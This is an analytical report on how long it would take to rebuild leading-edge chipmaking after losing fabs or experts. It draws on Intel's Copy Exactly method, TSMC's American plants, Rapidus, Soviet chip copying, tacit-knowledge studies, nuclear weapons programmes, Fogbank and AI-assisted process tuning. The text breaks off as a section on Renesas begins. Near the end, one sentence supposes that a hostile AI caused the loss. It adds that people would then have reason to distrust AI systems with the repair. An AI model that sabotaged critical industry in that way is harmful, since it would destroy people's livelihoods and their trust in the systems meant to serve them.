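Companies have often moved a chip process to a new site, and a few have tried to reproduce someone else's. The teams doing this had different combinations of experienced people, documents, machines and help from a working fab. Teams with all four could match the original fab's yields very quickly, while those with only designs and machines took years and sometimes never made the chips in quantity.

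### Intel's identical fabs

In the 1980s Intel had six large plants that supposedly ran the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes. Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product between plants was "next to impossible". He told the 21 managers in the room that every fab would now be the same, and that they could not outvote him.

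Intel used a method it called Copy Exactly to move a process to a new site. Engineers improved the process in a development fab until its yields were high, then reproduced the fab elsewhere. They copied the machines, software and settings, as well as building details such as the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them.

Intel copied so much because nobody could predict which details mattered. Air pressure and the temperature of rinse water could affect the chips, and the wrong length of cooling hose once had catastrophic results. If two fabs differ in a hundred ways, an engineer with a bad wafer has a hundred possible causes to check. When one of Intel's copied lines had trouble with its metal wiring, engineers only had to check the few known differences and look for copying errors. After a week-long experiment, they found the cause, a typing mistake in a recipe.

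Before Intel adopted its Copy Exactly method, its new plants took two years to reach the original plant's yield. With the method, they matched it almost immediately, according to Lécuyer (2019) in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*. Much of his evidence comes from interviews with the managers responsible, so the true gain may have been smaller.

Intel could copy everything except the workforce. Some of what affected the chips, such as how carefully a technician serviced a machine, was hard to measure and therefore hard to write down, so engineers still travelled. Teams from the development and production fabs inspected each other's lines and listed every difference they found, and Intel sent the staff of new fabs to work in the development fab first.

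Intel was still transferring processes identically from its Oregon development fab in 2022, according to VentureBeat's *intel opens 3b factory expansion in oregon*. In 2023 it began high-volume production in Ireland with an EUV process from Oregon. Construction in Ireland had started in early 2019, according to Intel's *Find Out More About the Leixlip Campus*, so it took more than four and a half years to reach high-volume production. Copying a process quickly doesn't help much while the building is unfinished or engineers are still working on the original process.

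A rebuilder could use only part of the Copy Exactly method. If every leading-edge fab were gone, engineers might still find the pipe diameters in the records, but they couldn't compare a suspect wafer with a good one from the original line. The method also conflicts with buying the newest machines. A company that wanted to restore an old process quickly might do better with the machine models the recipe was written for, even though newer ones expose more wafers an hour.

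Intel had also learned from the fabs of Oki and Sanyo, two Japanese companies that made some of its older chips. Its engineers made long stays there in 1985 and 1986. Earlier visitors had found yields of around 90 per cent, while Intel's average was about 50. Intel had passed 80 per cent by 1992. That improvement took seven years even though its engineers could study better fabs in person, but Intel was also upgrading its cleanrooms, automating its plants and moving to harder chips at the same time.

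### TSMC's two American plants

TSMC opened its first American plant, WaferTech in Washington State, as a joint venture with three customers. It decided on the project in 1996 and began production in 1998. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that nearly every cost exceeded the estimates and that coordination with headquarters in Taiwan was difficult. TSMC put its senior vice-president of operations in charge, and it took four years to get the plant running normally. Even then, profit margins were 20 to 25 per cent lower than on identical products from Taiwan.

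TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, blamed problems with costs, people and culture, and did not mention bad chips. WaferTech therefore took four years to become an orderly business, but it may have reached good yields well before that. After a disaster, a government could accept high costs, but it would still have to deal with managers and engineers who misunderstood one another.

TSMC prepared more carefully for Arizona. From 2021 it sent American recruits to train in working fabs in Taiwan, many for a year or more. It also moved experienced staff to Arizona, and by 2024 about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. Developsense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023) summarises a Guardian article about the move. According to the article, documents alone worked poorly, and it mattered most to have people in the same place, where they could watch how others solved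 problems.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at the fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. American and Taiwanese employees also disagreed about working hours and management. The fab started volume production in late 2024, a little ahead of the revised date.

That October the head of TSMC Arizona said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons why this comparison favours Arizona. Fabs in Taiwan had used the 4-nanometre process in volume for more than two years, so engineers had finished adjusting it before the transfer. Arizona was also making mostly small chips of about 1 square centimetre, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 8 square centimetres.

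Under the yield formulas, chip size can change yield by far more than four points, so a fab that made only small chips could be dirtier than its rival and still report much better yields. But even if Arizona's yield was a few points lower, it had nearly matched a mature fab's from the start of volume production, as Intel did with Copy Exactly.

TSMC runs its own gas plants in Taiwan but chose not to copy this arrangement in Arizona, where it buys gas from Linde. In 2025 a failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues also note that most suppliers of TSMC's raw materials had no facilities in Arizona, so the fab still relied on deliveries and engineers from Asia. The fab achieved its good yields with Taiwan's support. If Taiwan were lost, it would have to find other materials and solve its own problems.

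### Starting almost from nothing in Japan

Rapidus is the closest recent case to a country rebuilding leading-edge chipmaking without its own experts. Large Japanese companies founded it in August 2022, with government support, to make 2-nanometre chips, more than a decade after Japanese chipmakers had stopped developing advanced logic processes. Rapidus licensed IBM's 2-nanometre technology and sent more than a hundred engineers to work with its researchers in Albany, New York.

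IBM made a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021, but it had given up its production fabs in 2015. So Rapidus received a process that had worked in a laboratory but that nobody had used for mass production. Its engineers had no production fab to train in or copy.

Rapidus started construction in September 2023, and its pilot line in Chitose began running in April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). That took 19 months, about as long as the emergency schedule for a fab with an experienced owner. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working transistors of the new type used in 2-nanometre chips, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

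Progress then slowed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Rapidus had still not made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, by November 2026, 19 months after the pilot line started. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) relays their account and explains that engineers needed the cell by the summer of 2026 to finish the process in time for mass production by March 2028. The company was therefore at least several months late.

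Making a working transistor is much easier than making a working memory cell. Each SRAM cell contains several transistors whose electrical properties must closely match, and tiny variations between them can stop the cell from storing data reliably. An advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of these cells. If a chip has 300 million and one in 300 million fails at random, the average chip has one bad cell and only 37 per cent of chips have none. Designers add spare cells to replace bad ones, but Rapidus first has to make a cell that works at all. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also distinguishes between the transistors the company has shown and the memory it needs.

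Rapidus told EconoTimes that it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and that its research was confidential. In December the company changed its plan. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, cites a Nikkei report that Rapidus would at first make only standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots. The AI chips would follow after April 2028 because they need a more complex design kit, the rules and models customers use to design chips for the process. An executive gave growing customer demands as the reason and did not mention SRAM.

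If the new plan holds, Rapidus will have taken a little over five years to make its first commercial chips and almost six to make AI chips. Lack of money is probably not the main reason for the long timeline, since the Japanese government had set aside more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion), according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). Customers have been harder to find, though they would be waiting after a disaster. In July 2026 Rapidus had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

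Patel, Lee and Koch write that restoring advanced logic chipmaking from zero would take decades, but they give no calculation. The Rapidus case suggests a shorter time for a country that can still buy every machine and train its people abroad. If the SRAM problem were not solved, the estimate of decades would look more reasonable, at least for a country whose experts had all died.

### What Liang Mong-song took with him

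Liang Mong-song was one of TSMC's most senior researchers. In the podcast interview *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, Jon Y says that Liang lost a contest to lead research there, left for Samsung and recruited a group of TSMC engineers. Liang persuaded Samsung to abandon its gradual plans and go straight to the leading edge. He formally joined in 2011. Samsung began selling 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, a few months before TSMC had an equivalent, and won back a large part of Apple's business.

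TSMC sued Liang over trade secrets and put some of its researchers on a night shift to keep development going around the clock. Jon Y says the night shift lasted a year or two and let TSMC overtake Samsung again. A rebuilder with enough engineers could do the same, since a night shift could act on evening results without waiting until morning. But the wafers would still take months to go through the line.

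SMIC was making 28-nanometre chips when Liang joined in 2017. It began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022. These are the most impressive results of any transfer without the original company's cooperation, and they came from a small group with an exceptional leader.

However, the story gives one man too much of the credit. Jon Y has never met Liang and relies on people who worked with him. Samsung was already one of the world's best chipmakers, with thousands of engineers and working fabs. Liang wrote in his December 2020 resignation letter to SMIC that more than 2,000 engineers had worked under him there for three years. The experts he brought could tell these engineers which approaches had worked at TSMC, which probably saved many failed experiments, but the experts couldn't have run the experiments alone.

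SMIC had also grown out of an earlier and larger move of engineers. Richard Chang, who had run a chip company in Taiwan and sold it to TSMC, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 and brought many Taiwanese engineers with him. Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* that in 2001 SMIC had 393 engineers from abroad, mostly from Taiwan, alongside about 650 local ones. The company expected each experienced engineer to train two new ones.

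Such a group might bring less knowledge today. Jon Y says that Taiwan's chipmakers ran their work much more openly in the 2000s and have since divided it into compartments. A defector or survivor would now probably know one part of the process very well and little about the rest.

### Copying without the people

The Soviet Union and East Germany tried to copy Western chips with little help from the people who had made them. Their spies and trading companies obtained designs, sample chips and restricted machines. Miller recounts that in the 1960s the Soviet minister for electronics gave engineers a Texas Instruments chip and told them to copy it exactly, within three months.

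The order resembled Intel's Copy Exactly method, but the engineers had only the finished chip to work from. A microscope reveals the pattern of a chip's circuits, but not how hot the furnace was, how pure the chemicals were or how many chips the maker threw away. Smuggled machines also came without spare parts or visits from their manufacturer.

For simple chips this was enough. In 1980 East Germany began producing its copy of the Z80, an American processor from 1976, and used it widely. More advanced chips were much harder. In September 1988 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, received samples of an East German one-megabit memory chip, about two years after Japanese companies had started selling theirs. East Germany collapsed before it could mass-produce the chip. The two-year lag for a first sample was small, but it is a poor measure of how far behind the factories were.

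Lack of knowledge was only one reason Soviet chipmaking lagged the West for decades. The Soviet bloc also had poor materials, faced export controls, and had few of the consumer buyers whose orders paid for Western fabs. It was copying technology that kept improving. A rebuilder would be trying to regain a fixed level of technology and could openly ask surviving suppliers for help, so its lag need not last as long.

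Written documentation may not be enough to transfer a process, even when both companies want the transfer to succeed. An adviser at ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, described one case in Semiconductor Engineering's *Transferring Skills Getting Harder*. Another company gave ASE a packaging process that it said was ready for manufacturing, but ASE needed "a painful year and two months" to make it work. Rebuilding lost chipmaking would likely be harder, because packaging is simpler than making the chip itself and the other company still existed to answer questions.

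### Who knows how to fix a fab

*Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability* (Weber and Von Hippel, 2001) helps explain why documents are not enough to transfer a chip process. The researchers interviewed 37 industry experts about 69 problems with yield, processes or equipment that had eventually been solved. The cases came from every part of chipmaking in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The study examined 398 points at which a chipmaker and its supplier either worked together on the problem or did not.

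The chipmaker was responsible for the problem in 68 of the 69 cases and decided who would work on it and where. But it often didn't know enough to solve the problem alone. In a second paper with the same title, Weber (2002) concluded that both sides had knowledge needed for the solution. Neither could share its knowledge quickly enough to avoid heavy losses, so companies sent their problem solvers to each other's sites. This limited the losses but created a shortage of experts.

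Weber proposed diagnosing and repairing machines over the internet, and toolmakers now do much more of this. Remote help would let one surviving specialist advise several new fabs, but only if the specialist's company still exists. Losing the toolmakers would therefore stop deliveries of new machines and also slow every production ramp-up, because fabs would lose half of the knowledge they need to find faults.

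The sample is biased because the experts were describing problems that somebody had solved. It can't show how often a fab failed to solve a problem, which would be the main worry for anyone trying to rebuild.

### Two years without the original fab

The table compares the cases. Times start with the project or, for Samsung and SMIC, with Liang's arrival.

| Case | What the newcomers received | Original production fab to consult | First results | Commercial production |
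|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's copied fabs | People, documents, identical machines, support | Yes | – | Original's yield almost at once, after construction |
| WaferTech | People, process, support | Yes | Production after about 2 years | Normal operation took 4 years |
| TSMC Arizona | People, documents, machines, support | Yes | – | 3 to 4 years, with yields close to Taiwan's |
| Rapidus | Licence, training, new machines | No, only a research line | Transistors after 3 years | Planned after 5 to 6 years |
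| Samsung, 14 nm | Liang and colleagues | No | – | About 4 years |
| SMIC, 14 nm | Liang and colleagues | No | – | About 2 years |
| East Germany, one-megabit memory | Foreign designs and machines | No | Samples in 1988 | Never |

When a copied fab had problems, Intel and TSMC could always consult the original fab for the site-specific knowledge described in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Their fast ramps are therefore a good guide to recovery from a regional loss if the company still has another fab running the same process, but a poor guide to recovery from the loss of all leading-edge fabs.

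SMIC's 14-nanometre process is a better guide to that case. The company's leaders knew the kind of process they wanted, but they could not visit TSMC or openly use its records. They took about two years to start production, at first in small volumes. TSMC's survivors would have full records and many more experienced colleagues, but their target would be harder than 14 nanometres, and they might not have the support of a company with many working fabs.

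If the people and records survive, about two years from installed machines to commercial production therefore seems reasonable. The forgetting model gave a similar estimate, 27 months, for a fab restarting after a long pause. If most of the experts were dead but IBM or another research group could still teach newcomers, Rapidus's five to six years would be a better starting estimate. Even that might be too short, because Rapidus can get help from toolmakers who are helping other companies with the same machines.

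### How many experienced people are enough

These cases suggest that one new fab needs several hundred to about a thousand experienced people. TSMC brought roughly 1,100 people from Taiwan to Arizona, about one for each local employee. SMIC, which was making simpler chips, started with 393 recruits from abroad. A much smaller group was enough to redirect Samsung, but only because Samsung already had the rest of the people it needed. Rebuilders might manage with fewer people if those people covered every specialism and slower progress was acceptable.

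Newcomers can learn quickly if someone is there to teach them. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the teams developing 7-nanometre processes were mostly new people, because companies were replacing teams at each node instead of retraining them. This worked, although the new teams missed some lessons their predecessors had learned. In the same article, a manager at Applied Materials says that within three months, mentoring cut the variation caused by differences between workers by 5 per cent.

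The supply of teachers could limit how many fabs start at once. TSMC had more than 83,000 employees in 2025, 87 per cent in Taiwan. If all the staff in Taiwan were lost, about 10,800 would remain. That would be almost enough for ten fabs at 1,100 each, but the 10,800 include office staff and many people who work in older fabs in China, Japan and Washington State. Patel and colleagues think that, even in normal times, building a plant in the United Arab Emirates might have held back work in Arizona, because only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers were available to start a fab abroad.

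Suppose that only 1,100 suitable people survived. They start one fab with an equal number of newcomers, and after two years everybody is experienced enough to teach. Half of them then leave to start a second fab, and both fabs hire newcomers to fill the gaps. The number of fabs doubles every two years, reaching eight after six years. The tenth could not start until year eight, and would then need time to ramp up. With 11,000 suitable survivors, all ten could start at once.

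## Studies of skills that written instructions do not carry

If most experienced engineers had died, a rebuilding effort would depend on what they had written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi doubted that such records could be complete. His sentence "We can know more than we can tell" is still the usual summary of tacit knowledge. Most people can ride a bicycle, but few could explain how, and children do not learn to ride from written instructions.

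Polanyi had a political reason for stressing this. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared government planning of science and argued that a state could never take possession of such personal knowledge. His motive doesn't make him wrong, but cases where people tried to work from documents alone are better evidence than his argument.

### Lasers, crystals and cyclotrons

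In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new Canadian design that sends an electric discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure. Collins found that nobody built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who already had a working laser. Advice from people who had never built one did not help, and some laboratories failed even with a good informant.

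Collins later gave an example of what the papers had left out. The wire from a capacitor to one of the electrodes had to be short, but at first nobody knew this. Researchers who copied the layout of a working laser ended up with a short wire. Others worked from the circuit diagram, put the heavy capacitor wherever was convenient and used a longer wire, and their lasers failed.

Once somebody understood the problem with the wire length, they could explain the solution in a single sentence. Other skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to teach in words even when people understand them well. A rebuilder would have to discover an unrecorded wire length only once, but every new worker would have to practise a manual skill.

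Relearning can be slow even for experts. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, which Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. Collins attributed the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and partly to a lack of trust, since the Western groups had to believe the Russian result before repeating it was worth years of effort.

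Dennis describes the same difficulty with cyclotrons, early machines for accelerating particles. The Berkeley group that invented them published many papers, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring a Berkeley student. Companies now sell particle accelerators as finished products. Similarly, the standard method of copying DNA once worked only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Much of the tacit knowledge is now built into the equipment, so users depend on its makers staying in business.

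### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a weapon would have to go through something like the original invention again. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that "their knowledge dies with them" when such designers die without successors.

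Their evidence begins with the first American bomb project, whose physicists thought the bomb would be easy to design once they had the material for it. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article). Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

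The two sociologists also interviewed American designers, who insisted that even their best computer programs could not replace human judgement. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 good designers at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had a reason to stress judgement, because it was an argument for continuing nuclear tests. But colleagues who favoured a test ban agreed that programs could not replace it.

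Countries that built the bomb later were in a position closer to a rebuilder's. The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from a spy's detailed description. When its leader asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. It planned a research establishment of fewer than 400, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff. The table uses approximate dates from MacKenzie's book.

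| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description, no experienced people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Experienced people, few documents |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No experienced designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and some data, no experienced designers |
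| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

None of the later programmes was faster than the first, which fits the idea that documents save little time. But every country in the table succeeded within about ten years, which is a serious objection to the word "uninvented". Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme but causes more early failures, raises costs and adds time.

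The dates are also weak evidence about skill. Each of these countries had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say there is no way of knowing how long the design work alone would have taken. Some countries were in less of a hurry than wartime America or had less money. Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than it had. By then they knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, just as people rebuilding chipmaking would know that leading-edge chips could be made.

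The table leaves out failures, though. Iraq started its program in the mid-1970s, bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the published literature thoroughly, but still had no weapon in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. In the United States, a second weapons laboratory failed its first two tests despite having full access to the first one's records. Its designers had deliberately tried something different, so a more cautious team might have succeeded.

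A weapons programme can succeed with one working device, but a fab has to repeat a thousand steps on every wafer, so these four to ten years are closer to the time a rebuilder would need to make its first working chips than to the time it would need to reach commercial yield. On the other hand, chip engineers could openly use their own industry's complete records, whereas most weapons programmes worked in secret with fragments of other people's information.

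Losing skilled people is only part of losing an industry. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. If universities, chemical plants and customers survived, a chip industry would be much easier to restore than the loss of its engineers might suggest.

### Fogbank

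Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The effort to make it again is a better parallel to rebuilding chipmaking than the weapons programmes are, because an organisation had run a difficult manufacturing process, stopped, and later needed the same product. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed new Fogbank to refurbish one type. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the production plant, leaving only a small pilot plant.

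The agency recognised this risk in 2000. One of its reports on an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". The agency estimated that staff would need two years in a new plant to relearn the process, and scheduled the plant to open in March 2005. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant. They learned there that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but the agency moved the money for this work to other programmes, and staff did less of it than planned.

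The new plant opened about a year late. It was the site's first new manufacturing plant in 30 years, and the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the agency discovered that its final batches of Fogbank were faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008.

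GAO put the agency's extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays a 2009 account from a Los Alamos journal. Staff had reconstructed the old process for making Fogbank from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one had. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so engineers had to change the process to put it back. If the original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered, even complete notes of what they knew would not have helped, though a chemical analysis of their raw materials might have.

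In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe but said that retirements had made a new plant harder to start. The center read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than lost expertise.

The dates partly support that reading. The plant opened in about the spring of 2006 and was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so recovering the lost expertise took roughly the two years that the agency had allowed. The money spent on it was trivial by the standards of chipmaking. The other six years between 2000 and 2008 went mainly into planning, construction and waiting. GAO noted that the warhead's one-year delay almost exactly matched the plant's.

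Fogbank was only one material, and national laboratories could help with it. A rebuilt fab would use hundreds of chemicals and gases, many from new suppliers. One of these materials could be purer than the original and still ruin the chips, and engineers would see only a low yield with no obvious cause. But unlike the Fogbank team, they wouldn't have to reproduce the old product exactly, because a different process would do if it made good chips.

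### How much of a fab's knowledge is in its computers

In the podcast interview already discussed, Patel describes etching engineers who know little about the finished chip. An engineer might know only how hydrogen fluoride behaves at different pressures and temperatures, and Patel says a lot of the work is intuition. Jon Y adds that professors at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University still pass such knowledge from master to apprentice. If he is right, some of the teachers work outside the fabs and could survive a disaster that destroyed the fabs but spared the universities.

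Patel also believes that Chinese hackers already have ASML's files, and that the machines are very hard to build even so. He offers no proof of the theft. China's slow progress with mirrors would fit his view, but it would equally fit a theft that missed the important files.

In *Tacitness, Codification of Technological Knowledge and the Organization of Industry* (2002), the economist Margherita Balconi found that automation in modern factories had moved much of what skilled workers once knew into software and data. Companies still relied on people's unwritten knowledge, but more for solving problems than for running the process.

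Chipmaking has gone a long way in this direction. An article by the industry association SEMI calls automated process control, in which software uses measurements to correct a machine's settings, "old technology" for some steps. Several hundred machines in a fab can produce millions of data points a day, but according to the article, fabs often struggle to get the right data or to decide whether to trust it. People unfamiliar with the fab would find this harder if they had to search the same data after a disaster.

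Both accounts can be true because they describe different work. Software can hold a chamber at the right pressure for years without human intuition, but when yield falls for no obvious reason, a person who has seen something similar before may save months.

Written training material is a poor substitute for the data or the person because it goes out of date quickly. When 7-nanometre chips were new, Jim Jozwiak, who supervised training at the memory maker Micron, told Semiconductor Engineering that a five-hour class had once been enough to update most engineers, but that ten years later it took more than ten hours and the content was obsolete within months. Preparing it meant consulting dozens of experts, since very few people knew the whole subject. A rebuilder would probably learn more from the machines' logs, which would be current to the last day of production.

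Codification also changes which losses matter most. If a fab's technicians died, the programs in its etching machines would still exist wherever somebody had kept a copy, but if the toolmaker were gone too, there might be nobody who could alter those programs for new hardware.

### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) estimated the monetary value of an engineer's experience and tested how much of that experience software could replace. They worked at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, and turned the tuning of one etching step into a game.

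The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose settings such as gas flows, pressure, power and wafer temperature. A simulator calibrated with real data gave them measurements and a picture of the resulting hole, and they tried again until the hole matched a target shape. Each combination of settings cost an imaginary $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of combinations cost another $1,000 for the machine. About 3 in 100,000 random combinations met the target.

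Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers needed about half as much money as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first and then struggled near the end, when they had to get every measurement right at once.

Three algorithms played the same game, making 100 attempts each. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. None had been trained on etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped most of the others at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

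The mixed strategy did far better. The best engineer first narrowed the range of settings, then handed the work over to an algorithm. Handing over very early usually still cost more than having the engineer work alone, while handing over late meant the engineer had already wasted money on the difficult final adjustments. With the best timing and the best algorithm, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half what the engineer spent alone.

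A record could preserve much of what the engineer contributed. A random combination from the narrowed range was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the full range. The researchers estimated that random guessing within the narrowed range would have beaten the engineer's cost 13 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did without help. A rebuilder with old logs would know the range, and usually the final settings too. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms might play a larger part when a process only needs retuning, for example after a move to another machine. A rebuilder with good records would be in that situation.

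The sums are also small. If a leading-edge process has a thousand steps and half of them use plasma, tuning every plasma step at the best engineer's cost of $105,000 would come to about $53 million, or a quarter of one per cent of the cost of a $20 billion fab. Time is a bigger concern, and the game did not measure it. An engineer who tried four combinations per batch, the average in the game, would spend $105,000 in 21 batches. At two days a batch, this would take six weeks, and other engineers could tune other steps at the same time. An algorithm that tries one combination at a time might use fewer wafers but take more days.

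If tuning a single step takes only weeks, something else must account for most of the two years that a whole process seems to need. In a real fab, one step changes the conditions for the next, machines drift, and measurements contain errors. The game had none of these difficulties. Its players also knew exactly what shape they wanted, while newcomers without records might not know what a good intermediate result looked like.

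### What AI could replace

The algorithms in that test started from nothing, but current AI models have been trained on a great deal of chemistry and physics, so they could probably suggest sensible starting ranges. That was the part of the game where the 2023 algorithms were weakest. The review *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists an agent that already combines a language model with conventional machine learning to work out the properties of transistors. It also lists models trained on simulated manufacturing data, which would help where real measurements were lost.

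AI can also produce knowledge that people can use without it. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an automated system searched for the best way to grow thin films of gallium oxide, and the researchers extracted a rule from its results. A person then followed the rule by hand, adjusting temperature, power and two gas flows in turn. After 58 runs, the films were nearly as good as the system's best. Unlike a skill that has to be learned through apprenticeship, this rule can be written in a manual, though it covers only four settings and one film.

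Most published ideas for EUV are still plans. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a system that would detect slow changes in the photoresist process and correct the settings. The best evidence from real fabs is still TSMC's report that AI helps it validate new tools faster.

If data and computers survived, AI could take over much of the retuning, compare new machines with the logs of old ones, and answer newcomers' questions from the archive. According to a 2024 MRS conference abstract, the etching game can also measure how well training works. Newcomers could make their first few hundred mistakes in a simulator before the first machine was delivered.

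AI would help less with conditions that nobody had recorded. A model trained on every surviving document about Fogbank might have listed impurities as a possible cause, but somebody would still have had to make and test new batches. AI also cannot shorten the time a wafer takes to go through a fab. It could reduce the number of learning cycles by choosing better experiments, which may be its greatest value to a rebuilder.

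AI processors wear out, so people would gradually lose the help of AI systems during a long recovery unless older fabs could make replacements. If a hostile AI had caused the loss, people would also have good reason not to trust other AI systems with the repair.

### What rebuilders could recover, and how quickly

The table gives rough times for a rich country that still has the records and computers. They are judgements based on the cases above and the earlier estimate of about two years to restart a process.

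| Kind of knowledge | How rebuilders would recover it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings, settings, targets and software | From records, if the old programs still run | Weeks to months |
| Settings for one step on a new machine | By trial near the old settings, mostly with algorithms | Weeks |
| A complete process that works on new machines | By trial over many learning cycles | About 2 years with experienced people |
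| A condition nobody knew was important | By trial, after something fails | About a year each |
| Judgement about the causes of faults | By practice, preferably with a teacher | About 7 to 10 years for an expert |

The one-year figure for an unknown condition comes from Fogbank, where about a year passed between the faulty batches and good production. The last row is based on how many years of experience Lam's senior engineers had and how long weapons designers train. Newcomers would be useful long before they reached that level. In the etching game, engineers in their first year made the same progress as the senior engineers at about twice the cost, though they had doctorates and could learn from experienced colleagues at work.

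Unknown conditions could have the largest effect on the total rebuilding time. Suppose that in a thousand-step process, ten steps each depend on something nobody wrote down. Solving these problems one after another, at a year each, would take ten years, while separate teams solving them all at once would need only one. The actual time would fall somewhere between, because engineers can test parts of the process separately but some faults stay hidden until others are fixed. Surviving experts would reduce the number of problems by remembering some of the answers.

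The claim that chipmaking knowledge would die with its holders is partly right, because archives could not restore their judgement. But the Soviet, French and Chinese weapons programmes each developed the skills they needed in four to nine years without experienced designers, and the Fogbank team relearned its process in about two. The sapphire measurement took much longer, but no government was treating it as an emergency. If good records and a few experts survived, rebuilding a chip process in roughly five to ten years seems more plausible than taking several decades, provided that somebody could still supply the machines. Without the records, newcomers would also have to rediscover the targets and settings for each of a thousand steps, and none of these cases involved relearning so much at once.

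## How industries recovered after losing plants or people

Fires and earthquakes have damaged many fabs, but the people who ran them nearly always survived. The repair times therefore show how long it takes to replace buildings and machines when the knowledge is intact. Cases where an industry lost its people are harder to find. Two of the best come from Germany in the 1930s and 1940s. One is the optics company Zeiss, which the occupying powers broke up. The other is the universities, where the Nazis dismissed scientists and bombs destroyed buildings.

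### Three repairs at one fab

The Japanese chipmaker Renesas has had to restart its plant at Naka, north-east of Tokyo, after two earthquakes and a fire. The plant makes microcontrollers, the small processors that control engines, brakes and other parts of a car.

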